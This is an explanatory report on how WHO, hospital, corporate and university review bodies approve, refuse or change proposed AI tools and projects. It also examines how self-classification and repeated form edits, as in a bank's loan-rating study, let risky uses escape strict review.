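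### A committee whose outcomes are all on record

A World Health Organization (WHO) committee reviews the health guidelines that WHO staff develop, first as proposals and again as finished documents. It doesn't review AI tools, but its records include information that hospital counts leave out. Porgo, Ferri and Norris (2018), in *Common issues raised during the quality assurance process of WHO guidelines*, examined all 85 proposals that staff submitted for the first time from 2014 through 2017. The committee approved 38 (45%), conditionally approved 32 (38%) and did not approve 15 (18%). It approved a smaller share of the finished guidelines at the first attempt, 23 of 88 (26%).

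The committee later approved most of the proposals it did not approve at first. By mid-January 2018 it had approved 27 of the 32 conditional cases and seven of the 15 it had initially turned down, typically after one round of revision and about two months. In total, it approved 72 of 85 proposals (85%), including 34 (47% of those approved) that staff had revised to get approval.

CommonSpirit's figures resemble that final total because they show which tools ended up in use and which proposals the committee refused, but not whether it required changes before approving a tool. If the committee had required changes to 47% of the 260 active tools, it would have altered about 120 tools in addition to the 17 refusals. The true number of altered tools could be close to 120 or close to zero.

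WHO's refusal rate also varied widely from year to year. The committee refused two of 25 proposals in 2016 and nine of 29 in 2017, although Porgo and colleagues found no statistically significant trend over the four years. One year's refusal rate at a hospital that makes fewer decisions is therefore weak evidence of how strict its committee is.

Even WHO's records don't show how many of the changes mattered. Every proposal that failed to win full approval had a problem with the guideline's contributors, but Porgo and colleagues put badly chosen groups and badly described ones in the same category. Replacing a badly chosen group could change the advice that patients receive, unlike describing the same group more clearly.

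### Why committees say no

CommonSpirit is the only system in the table with both a count of more than one refusal and a list of reasons. Barchi told Wicklund that the first 15 refusals involved concerns about clinical effectiveness, how an outside company might use data, and algorithmic bias. At least some of these refusals therefore addressed possible harm to patients, but he did not say how many involved each concern, so the number could be small.

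Elsewhere, the reasons tend to concern benefit and cost. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems mastering subtraction in the AI era*, Montefiore's chief data officer says Montefiore approves tools that should reach a set number of patient encounters, measurably raise productivity, or meet a cost or volume target. It denies the rest, and he wants to remove approved tools that fall short of their promised results. Intermountain first checks whether a tool advances the organization's mission, and one that doesn't is "off the table immediately." Stanford's ethics lab says it sometimes helps the hospital refuse a tool because the risks seem to outweigh the benefits, and sometimes because the benefits are too modest to justify the investment.

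A tool with little benefit can also be dangerous to patients. For example, a sepsis detector that misses many cases is a poor investment, and it is dangerous if nurses rely on it. Stanford's financial objection to its sepsis tool partly reflected this danger, because the projected costs included longer hospital stays for patients whose sepsis the tool missed. The one tool UW Health did not deploy performed badly and could have hurt patients if doctors had trusted it.

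But a committee that judges tools by value for money can stop a safe tool or approve a harmful one. Stanford's heart attack tool did not advance because it would affect only about 150 patients a year, which isn't evidence that it would have harmed them. A committee that mainly judged value for money would probably approve the hypothetical call-ranking tool despite its racial bias, because follow-up calls work.

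## How often corporate review programs refuse or change AI products

Refusals are as hard to count at technology companies as they are at hospitals. Microsoft has publicly described its review program every year since 2023, and its count of the most sensitive cases has passed 1,900, but it hasn't said how many projects the reviewers refused or changed. Only a few named refusals at Microsoft, Google and IBM are on record, along with several products that gained safeguards while under review. The best numbers on whether a review changes AI projects come from a university.

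### How a product moves through Microsoft's reviews

Microsoft first wrote its internal AI rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, in 2019 and reorganized it in the year to mid-2026. A team that wants to release a generative AI product answers a few factual questions about it, and software uses the answers to assign the relevant requirements. Microsoft intends this to help employees who aren't experts in AI risk. It has also added checks on whether each release gets the right kind of assessment.

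An earlier questionnaire gives an idea of how this works. When the European Union's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring, Microsoft sent the questionnaire to its engineering teams to find existing systems that might fall under the ban. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), experts read the answers and followed up where something was unclear. The questions are now part of the tool that teams use for new systems. Microsoft's account of the newer routing doesn't include its questions or the share of answers that the quality checks corrected. That share matters because a team's answers determine how closely anyone looks at its product.

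A separate program called Sensitive Uses covers high-impact cases. Employees must report a project to it if the foreseeable use or misuse of the AI could do any of the following:

- have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritizes access to healthcare might
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alert in a factory might
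- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras with computer vision in public spaces might restrict the right to assemble.

The invented tool that ranks patients for follow-up calls would clearly meet the first condition.

Microsoft's 2023 policy paper *Governing AI* describes the review that follows. Reviewers read the team's impact assessment, work through the issues with the team and consult specialists elsewhere in the company. They take novel or especially consequential cases to a panel with members from engineering, research, human rights, law and customer-facing departments. The review ends with requirements written for that project, in addition to the Standard's. A 2024 Microsoft report gives the example of a workplace benefits chatbot that might invent answers about an employee's performance. Possible fixes include restricting the questions it answers and blocking its access to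 private data.

The 2026 Standard also adds a chapter on AI applications that Microsoft obtains from other companies for its employees or website visitors. The team that wants the application checks whether the use is restricted or sensitive. A restricted use can't go ahead, and a sensitive one goes to review. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company's Office of Responsible AI, which runs the Sensitive Uses program, defines the restricted uses and updates them periodically. The team also considers how people might misuse the application, adds safeguards, and records the remaining risk and its reasons for proceeding. It enters the application in an internal registry and monitors it after launch. Microsoft's own AI products fall under the rules for developers, even when the users are Microsoft employees.

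### What the case counts can't show

The caseload of Microsoft's Sensitive Uses program has grown quickly. Microsoft counted almost 150 cases from July 2022 to May 2023, 300 in all of 2023, and more than 450 from July 2025 to June 2026. In that last period, more than 30% of cases involved AI agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly 30% were projects for particular customers. The counts may not be strictly comparable, since Microsoft sometimes counts submissions received and sometimes reviews processed.

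In the same twelve months to June 2026, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release. Dividing 450 by 2,500 doesn't give the share of products that get the stricter review, because some products, such as Copilot Cowork, probably appear in both counts, and the Sensitive Uses program also takes AI that isn't generative.

All of these figures measure workload. If Microsoft refused 6% of sensitive cases, roughly CommonSpirit's rate, it would have refused 27 of the 450 in the latest year and more than 100 since 2019. If it refused one case a year, the published figures would be the same. So outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft is stricter than a hospital committee, or whether it became stricter or more lenient as AI agents arrived.

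Counting required changes would take more care than counting refusals. Microsoft says a Sensitive Uses review ends in project-specific requirements, so counting every requirement as a change could put the rate of altered projects close to 100%. But a requirement changes nothing if the team had already planned to meet it. A more useful figure would be the share of cases in which reviewers required something the team had not planned and then confirmed that the team had done it.

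### Whether the reviews caused the safeguards

Microsoft publishes case studies rather than counts of how often its reviews refuse or change products. Its 2026 report describes Sensitive Use reviews of Copilot Cowork and Copilot Health. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* describes another, of the memory feature in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which retains information about users between conversations. These three cases equal less than 1% of a year's submissions.

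Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings, came under review because it acts on its own. It asks for approval before it sends or changes things, flags suspected hidden instructions in outside material, labels its output as AI-assisted, and can reach only data that its user can already open. Microsoft gave it to an early-access group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

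At least one of those safeguards, the limit on data access, can't be credited to the review. Microsoft's 2025 report, published before Cowork existed, already describes that limit as core to the design of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which includes Cowork. The reviewers helped identify the main risks, but in its report on Cowork, Microsoft attributes the safeguards to the product team and doesn't explain which ones the reviewers demanded. Microsoft also writes that tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks, but gives no figures and doesn't say what it compared Cowork with.

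The account of Copilot Health is similar. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries helped evaluate the product, and it displays answers written by Harvard Health on more than 500 common conditions and treatments. Microsoft released it in May 2026 to a limited group of adults in the United States. These are substantial precautions for a health chatbot, but Microsoft also writes that the product team built the company's AI principles into the design "from the outset," which suggests that the team would have taken some of them even without a review.

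An older case links the safeguards to the reviewers more directly. Smart Impression drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The main danger is that the draft will mention something the radiologist didn't find or leave out something important. Microsoft writes in its 2025 report that the product team added safeguards to meet requirements from the Sensitive Uses team. The feature runs only when a radiologist asks for a draft, and the radiologist must review and approve the draft before it can enter a patient's record. The effect may be smaller than it looks, since radiologists presumably checked their own summaries before the feature existed.

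The most convincing case is Custom Neural Voice, which can reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. It could help people who are losing their voices, but also someone who wants to fake a politician's speech. According to Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), Microsoft's review panel debated it for more than two years and consulted the company's president, Brad Smith, before allowing a full release in February 2021. Customers must apply and explain what they want the voice for, trained staff must approve each purchase, and Microsoft must verify that the person whose voice is copied has consented. A sales team would be unlikely to choose a two-year delay and rules that turn away customers, so it's reasonable to credit the review with much of the delay and the restrictions.

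Microsoft later extended the same idea to other sensitive services under a policy called Limited Access. Customers must apply, and Microsoft approves only uses that fit its principles. Rejected applications are also refusals of risky uses, but they happen after the product has passed its own review, so the Sensitive Uses count might not include them.

To show whether review caused a product to change, Microsoft would have to publish what the team first proposed, what the reviewers required and what the company released. The World Health Organization's guideline committee kept records good enough for outsiders to count the proposals that needed revision. A company might reasonably withhold the details of an unreleased product, but it could publish totals.

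### The refusals on record

Microsoft has confirmed that it turned down projects because of Sensitive Uses reviews, but has not said how many. Its standard example is a California police agency's request for face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras, apparently the traffic-stop case mentioned earlier. Smith explained the refusal at a Stanford conference in April 2019. Claims Journal (2019) reports that Microsoft had concluded officers would hold innocent women and minorities for questioning disproportionately often, because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men.

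Smith described a second refusal at the same event. A customer wanted face recognition on cameras throughout the capital of a country that Freedom House, a nonprofit that rates political rights, classed as not free. Microsoft declined because the system would have suppressed freedom of assembly. Smith named neither customer, and the article doesn't link the second refusal to a formal review.

Both decisions predate the published case counts. Microsoft's 2023 paper counts cases from July 2019, three months after Smith spoke. If the later totals start from the same date, the 1,900 submissions don't include the company's best-known refusal. The paper says Microsoft has declined other projects too, but it describes only the California case.

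A year later, Microsoft went further when Smith announced that it would not sell face recognition to any US police department until the country had a national law grounded in human rights. Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*, reports that the announcement came a day after Amazon suspended police use for a year, and in the same week that IBM said it would stop selling the technology. This was a company policy, and Vanian doesn't say it resulted from a review. It probably prevented more police deployments than any single refusal could, and left reviewers fewer such requests to refuse.

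Google's best-documented refusal led to a wider ban on similar deals. In September 2020 a financial firm asked Google's cloud business for AI that would help it decide whom to lend to. Google wanted a share of the credit scoring market, which it expected to be worth billions of dollars a year. Reuters reports that a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers unanimously voted against the project that October, reasoning that a system trained on past lending would risk repeating past discrimination. The committee then ruled out all deals related to creditworthiness until such concerns could be resolved, though it told the sales team that Google hoped to build credit products someday.

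A more senior group at Google, of over a dozen top executives and engineers, held back new features for reading people's emotions, partly out of concern that facial expressions mean different things in different cultures. That decision led Google's cloud unit to review a service that had been on sale for six years, since 2015, and sorted faces into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM for face recognition that could spot fevers and masks. An IBM board of about 20 department heads declined the request, concluding that people could do the checks with less intrusion on privacy.

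In the table, a dash means that the source in the last column gives no figure.

| Program | Period | Submissions | Refusals | Changes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Sensitive Uses | July 2019 to May 2023 | over 600 | Some, no number | — | Microsoft, 2023 |
| Microsoft, Sensitive Uses | 2023 | 300 | — | — | Microsoft, 2024 |
| Microsoft, Sensitive Uses | July 2025 to June 2026 | over 450 | — | — | Microsoft, 2026 |
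| Microsoft, Sensitive Uses | 2019 to June 2026 | over 1,900 | — | — | Microsoft, 2026 |
| Microsoft, generative AI reviews | July 2025 to June 2026 | nearly 2,500 | — | — | Microsoft, 2026 |
| Google | 2020 to 2021 | — | Credit scoring project; new emotion-reading features held back | — | Reuters |
| IBM | 2020 | — | Fever and mask recognition | — | Reuters |

Most of these refusals were of customers' requests. When the product was the company's own, reviewers more often attached conditions, as with Custom Neural Voice, although Google's hold on emotion reading is an exception. One possible reason is that a company can redesign its own product until the risk is acceptable, whereas a police force that wants to scan every driver has already decided on the use. A less flattering reason is that turning away one customer usually costs less than abandoning a product. Google's credit decision is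 better evidence that reviewers can act against commercial interest, because it closed off a market that Google wanted to enter, but a tally of refusals would count it the same as turning away one customer.

These stories come from Reuters interviews with the companies' ethics chiefs, who had good reason to talk about refusals that reflected well on them and little reason to discuss any harmful projects they had approved. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that truly transparent and independent company committees might be better than any other solution, but that he didn't think they were realistic.

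### A university board that asked whether review changed anything

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review has handled fewer cases than Microsoft but has published much more about their outcomes. It reviews AI research proposals, and researchers can't receive their grant from a large AI institute at the university until they complete the review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that ordinary ethics boards often decline to review AI research because US rules direct them to protect a study's human subjects, not society at large.

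Researchers submit a statement with their grant application, usually about a page for the smaller grants. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain what they will do about them. The board began asking for that explanation after early applicants named risks only to argue that they were unlikely. Once the institute has picked the proposals it wants to fund, at least two professors read each proposal, including one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. Some projects then go ahead with written comments, while others have to respond and perhaps revise their plans. The board can recommend against funding as a last resort, but the institute makes the final decision.

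In its first year, the board reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked the teams behind 16 of them (39%), including all six large-grant proposals, to respond to its concerns. It eventually supported all 41.

The board refused none of the 41 proposals, but this does not establish that it would approve anything. With so few proposals, zero refusals is statistically compatible with an underlying refusal rate of up to about 7%, which is at least as high as CommonSpirit's. The board also saw only proposals that the institute already wanted to fund, and it saw them early enough that researchers could still change their plans.

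In one of the large projects, a team wanted to build AI tutors that would keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that a system rewarded for retaining students might focus on those who were easiest to retain and neglect those most likely to drop out, who often come from poorer families. The invented patient-ranking tool had a similar fault. In response, the researchers promised to work with experts in educational equity throughout the project, test the system with diverse groups, and design it on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room.

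Another case ended with a weaker commitment. A team developing sensors to detect stress at work acknowledged that oppressive employers or governments could use them for surveillance. After meeting with one of the board's chairs, the researchers described how they would protect their data but not what would happen once somebody commercialized the technology. They eventually agreed to explain the privacy features of their design, and why these mattered, in every paper from the project. The board accepted this, although it does not bind employers who buy such a sensor.

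Bernstein and colleagues asked the seed-grant researchers whether the process had affected their work. Researchers from 23 of the 35 projects answered the survey. In 58% of the responses, researchers said that the review had influenced their project's design. The figure was 67% among those whom the board had asked to respond. If the review had influenced none of the 12 projects that didn't answer, the overall figure would drop to about 38%.

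The interviews suggest that definite changes were less common than influence in a looser sense. Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific part of their project that they had changed. One, who was working on sensors in buildings, reorganized the research around how to protect privacy. Another changed how the team worked with local experts. Six said it was too early to point to concrete changes but expected the review to shape the project. Five thought it had changed nothing. The last said it might have, but the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

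In 26 of the 35 seed projects, panelists' written comments raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned. These included 18 of the 25 projects that passed without further discussion. Panelists suggested specific ways to reduce a risk much less often than they raised a new one, and several researchers wanted more help judging how serious each problem was.

The interviews also give some direct evidence of deterrence. One engineer described the team's thinking before it submitted anything: "We don't want to be embarrassed by not having thought about obvious downstream harms." The team set aside two hours to think of ways its technology could be misused.

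These results probably make the process look somewhat better than it is. The people who designed the board also wrote the study, although they brought in outside researchers for the interviews. Nobody measured the attitudes of the researchers under review beforehand, and a few had applied for the grant partly because it included an ethics review. Academics at the start of a project also have less to lose from changing it than a company with a launch date. Among those who passed without having to respond, 37% would go through the process again only if it were required.

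A company could repeat the survey with little effort. Microsoft, for example, could ask the teams behind its 450 sensitive cases what they changed because of the review, and check their answers against the original proposals. If about a quarter of the teams named a specific change, as in the Stanford interviews, that would mean more than 110 altered projects a year.

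## Whether risky uses reach the strict review

Microsoft's total of 1,900 sensitive cases includes only projects that somebody reported as sensitive. If a team saw nothing sensitive in a harmful project, it would be missing from the total, and the strictest reviewers would have had no chance to fix it. A risky use can escape strict review if its team judges it low-risk, adjusts the answers on the form until the tier drops, never registers it, or gets approval for one use and later switches to another. Companies rarely publish how they classify their projects, so most of the evidence comes from employers, government agencies, a bank and hospitals.

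### When the proposer decides whether the rule applies

New York City lets employers decide whether its law on hiring software covers them. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, post the results, and notify applicants. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers using the same software can reach opposite answers, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

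For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). An employer with no posted audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may have done an audit and kept the results private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation the study calls "null compliance." The 18 audits would amount to 90% compliance if 20 of the employers used covered tools, but only 9% if 200 did.

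Gerchick et al. (2025) later looked for every public audit under the law and found 44 reports by early November 2024. That seems few for New York, but again nobody knows how many there should be.

Employers have good reasons to decide that they aren't covered. The city acts on complaints and has no power to look for violations. Fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost far more, and a published audit might help the plaintiff. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8, meaning the tool selected the less favored group at more than 80% of the rate of the comparison group. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in US discrimination cases. These tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. A company's gate has a similar problem if the teams most willing to register are those with the least to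 hide.

US federal agencies also classify their own AI uses, but they have to publish the results. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to identify "high-impact" uses, which need testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained staff and, where appropriate, a way for people to appeal. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that some uses, such as medical devices and biometric identification, are high-impact, but agency officials can decide that a particular use isn't.

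Officials set aside OMB's presumption that a use is high-impact for 110 uses in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 uses that agencies labeled high-impact, out of more than 3,600. If the presumption applied to all 445, officials set it aside in about 20% of cases (110 of 555). The share is higher if some of the 445 qualified without the presumption.

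Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that carried the Biden administration's equivalent labels in 2024, 175 kept a strict label and 32 lost it. Eight others gained one. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies kept the label about 85% of the time, although dropping it would have saved them work, which suggests that people who classify their own projects do not always choose the easy tier.

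The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) labeled only two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact, compared with 59% of uses at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at Homeland Security. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* describes one use that lost its high-impact label, a system from the data company Palantir that helps staff track information about parents separated from their children at the border. HHS says the system only extracts data from notices and its output isn't a principal basis for decisions. That may be correct, since staff can still read the notices. But an extraction error could delay efforts to trace a parent, no matter who makes the final decision. A planned tool that would "do the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays isn't even listed among the uses presumed high-impact. FedScoop cautions that the published information doesn't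 establish that HHS misclassified anything.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, because it often informs a person who then decides. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. The invented discharge office, for example, could truthfully say that nurses decide whom to call, even though the biased ranking would still put some of the sickest patients at the bottom of the nurses' list.

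Corporate forms rely on similar judgments. Microsoft's employees have to decide whether a project could have a "consequential impact" on someone's life opportunities, and the people who answer may also be the ones whose launch would be delayed. A company's review office can demand to see the tool, which New York's regulator can't do on its own initiative, but outsiders can't compare a company's risk tiers from one year to the next, as Brookings did for the agencies. The public cases show how a loosely worded test lets people exempt themselves, but not how often the exemptions are wrong.

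### When the proposer changes the answers

Staff can get around even a form with precise questions and an automatic result, as they did with a large European bank's system for consumer loans. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 applications handled by 5,634 loan officers at the bank from May 2008 to June 2010. This gate judged loans, not AI, but the data include every attempt to pass it and what happened afterwards, which studies of AI gates lack.

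A loan officer entered facts about the customer, such as income and debts, and software returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24. If the rating was worse than the cut-off, the software rejected the application and the officer could not overrule it. But the officer could change the entries and try again. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt. Officers generally didn't know that a separate risk management system stored all of them.

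Loan officers earned a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based largely on how much they lent and not on whether customers repaid. Getting a loan past the cut-off was worth about 20 times as much to an officer as improving its rating by one step. In one case, an application for €4,000 was rated 12 when the cut-off was 11. The officer raised the customer's monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950, cut the debts from €23,000 to €10,000, and got an 11, which passed. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, which failed, before going back to €10,000 and booking the loan.

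Berg and colleagues tested whether the cut-off caused this behavior by studying a rule change. On January 1, 2009, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but did not change the officers' sales targets. Applications that first scored 12 had previously passed but now failed, and officers made an average of 0.83 more attempts on them than before. The number of attempts hardly changed for applications that first scored between 1 and 11, which passed under both rules. After the tightening, officers made an average of 1.93 attempts on applications that first scored 11 and 2.76 on those that first scored 12.

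Some officers were no doubt correcting honest mistakes. If all of them were, loans that took many attempts should have defaulted about as often as others with the same final rating. Berg and colleagues compared how many customers in each group defaulted within a year.

| Period and final rating | Default rate, one or two attempts | Default rate, more than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, all ratings | 2.16% | 3.33% |
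| 2008, rating 14 (just passed) | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| From 2009, all ratings | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| From 2009, rating 11 (just passed) | 7.83% | 10.11% |

Among loans with the same rating, the difference was statistically significant only at the cut-off, where extra attempts could turn a rejection into an approval. Default rates were also higher when officers made attempts in quick succession, and when they lowered the figures entered for a customer's debts or expenses. Officers would have needed documents to support higher income or assets, but they could simply leave out a debt. The later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), concludes that manipulation was widespread and estimates that the incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

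The loan officer got an answer at once, could easily retry, and was paid for each success, whereas a team proposing an AI tool may fill in one form a year and have to explain its answers to a data scientist. The two situations are most alike when software displays the risk tier as the team types. A team that sees "high" appear when it enters "makes decisions about patients" can try "supports decisions about patients" and see whether the tier changes.

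Changing an answer can also be legitimate, as it is in Wells and colleagues' process when people come to understand a tool better. As the bank's records show, a company can tell the two kinds of change apart by keeping every version of the form and checking whether tools whose answers changed cause more trouble later. Most of the bank's suspicious-looking loans didn't default within the year, so a changed answer justifies a closer look but doesn't prove cheating.

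### Uses that nobody submits

A hospital may not know that software it already owns contains AI. UW Health is confident that its committee sees the models its own staff build, but Liao and colleagues are less sure that it sees AI inside a broader product that the vendor doesn't market as an algorithm. This gap could be large. In a 2024 US government survey, 71% of hospitals said they used predictive AI within their electronic health records, up from 66% a year earlier. Of the hospitals using it, 80% got at least some of it from the company that supplied their records system.

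The same survey asked hospitals with predictive AI how many of their models they had evaluated. For accuracy, 82% had evaluated at least some and 71% had evaluated all or most. For bias, the figures were 74% and 57%. So about four in ten could not say they had checked most of their models for bias, the kind of fault in the invented ranking tool. About half of that group didn't know whether their hospital checked for bias at all, and some of those hospitals may do so. The real gap may well be wider, because only about half of hospitals responded and a hospital can't report on models it doesn't know it has.

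Use grew fastest in billing, from 36% to 61% of these hospitals in a year, and in scheduling, from 51% to 67%. A committee that looks only at clinical tools could miss much of this growth. UW Health's committee, for instance, does not review financial models with no clear connection to care.

Federal inventories show that an organization's list of AI uses can leave most of them out. NASA reported 18 AI uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that actual use had not changed much. The list grew mainly because it now included research and development. These uses weren't secret, and many may be harmless, but anyone who relied on the 2024 list would have missed about 96% of the uses that appeared a year later. GAO examined 20 older agency inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Two listed things that turned out not to be AI. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short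 on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024.

General-purpose chatbots are even harder to track, because one approved program can have thousands of uses. By the end of 2025, more than three-quarters of major federal agencies had given at least one chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, according to an OMB official. For common commercial software, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that such uses exist instead of listing each one, but they must still list any high-impact uses individually. That requirement works only if somebody notices when an employee starts using the office chatbot for something high-impact, such as ranking applications for benefits.

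This kind of use isn't quite shadow AI, because the employer approved the software, but the result is much the same, since nobody has reviewed what the employee is doing with it. True shadow AI is even harder to count. People who paste work documents into a personal chatbot account may not want to say so, and free accounts don't appear in the company's purchasing records.

### When the use outgrows its approval

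On August 6, 2025, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* says the recordings covered millions of calls. It draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in the company and Israeli intelligence. Three of the intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

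Microsoft had already looked into its work for Israel's Ministry of Defense that spring, after employees and the public raised concerns. It hired an outside firm to help, interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the company's terms of service. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

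The Guardian's report prompted a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On September 25, just over four months after the company's all-clear, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that evidence supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, disabled specific cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, emails and other business records, without opening the customer's files. Smith said The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

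It isn't clear whether this use changed after Microsoft agreed to it or the company misunderstood it from the start. Microsoft told the reporters that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. An Israeli intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the unit needed space for audio files, and added that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out." Another source said that interest in storing calls from Gaza grew after the war began in October 2023, which would mean that the use had at least partly expanded over time. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

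A third possibility is that the local subsidiary knew more than headquarters did. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft investigated whether the subsidiary had been open enough about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The subsidiary's head and several managers in its governance division have since left. In that case, a stricter review at headquarters would have helped only if the subsidiary had passed on what it knew.

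Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in 2026, says the company is well into revising its pre-contract review of national security work. It doesn't say what reviewers will now ask or who can turn a contract down. Microsoft is also reconsidering how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries and which events should trigger a new review of an existing customer. Employees can now report concerns anonymously through a channel called Trusted Technology Review.

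The case is a poor test of Microsoft's AI reviews, because most of the alleged use was ordinary storage and Microsoft's summary doesn't mention a Sensitive Uses review. If the reporting is right, it does show how long a prohibited use can last, because the unit had been storing calls on Azure since 2022. Cutting off services may not have ended the practice, as the ministry reportedly planned to move the data to another cloud provider.

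### Ways to bring hidden uses to the reviewers

The simplest remedy is to ask for facts instead of judgments, as Microsoft now does when its software assigns requirements to new products. Friedler's question is easier to answer than OMB's, but it would send more uses to strict review. If agencies had kept the high-impact label on the 110 uses they exempted, the number under strict review would have risen by about 25%, from 445 to 555. Friedler's broader question might have added many more. The extra reviews could be worthwhile if they catch cases like the invented discharge office, which would answer a factual question honestly without expecting the answer to lead to strict review.

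Factual questions are less effective against people who want a particular answer, since the loan officers altered only factual entries. But Berg and colleagues found fewer repeat attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on records the officer couldn't edit, such as account activity. A company could likewise take some answers from its own systems instead of relying on the team's form. For example, IT records can show which patient files a tool reads and whether it can send messages.

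A company can also audit a sample of the uses that screening cleared. In the invented example of 1,000 proposals, screening cleared 865, of which 10 were harmful. If independent reviewers examined 100 of the 865 at random and recognized every harmful use they saw, they would find about 1.2 on average (100 × 10 ÷ 865), and about 29% of the time they would find none. One audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that screening catches harmful uses, but repeated audits would let the company estimate how many it lets through.

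The bank's risk managers regularly checked a random sample of loan documents, but officers still manipulated the entries. The checks may have prevented worse manipulation, but they were unlikely to catch a debt that an officer had left out. The study suggests that auditors should look first at cases that barely qualified for the easy path, especially after several quick changes to the answers.

Inventories help if people keep them current and someone compares them over time. NASA's jump from 18 uses to 425 suggests that clearer instructions can lead agencies to list many more uses. Brookings could identify the 32 downgrades only because it matched entries across years, which was difficult because some agencies hadn't given their uses permanent identification numbers. A company that gave each use a permanent number could list every use whose tier was lowered and have someone outside the team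 check the reasons.

Even a use listed in the right category may not get reviewed. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing their risks. OMB had given agencies until April 3, 2026 to adopt the required practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that Veterans Affairs filled in the missing sections for 90 uses and either retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said that it had paused or ended any use that fell short. Homeland Security published its update in July, months late. It had mostly completed the risk sections, ended some uses and moved others back to an earlier stage (FedScoop, 2026).

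Two agencies took some uses out of the strict category by relabeling them. The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot products. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system as not high-impact, although the agency's one high-impact use in operation still didn't meet all the requirements. The relabeling may be correct, since an office assistant isn't obviously used for important decisions, but it also exempted those uses from the requirements. A threat to shut uses down seems to have led to both real work and convenient relabeling, though completed forms don't show how good the work was.

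The TrustX framework lists events that trigger a new review when a use changes. Such a list is hard to apply at a cloud company that doesn't look at its customers' files, but the second Microsoft review found its evidence in the company's own business records. The leaked documents suggest that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's Dutch servers by July 2025. A rule that flagged unusual growth in a military customer's storage might have prompted questions much earlier, without anyone listening to a call. A hospital or company can monitor its own tools more easily, because it can usually see who uses them and for what.

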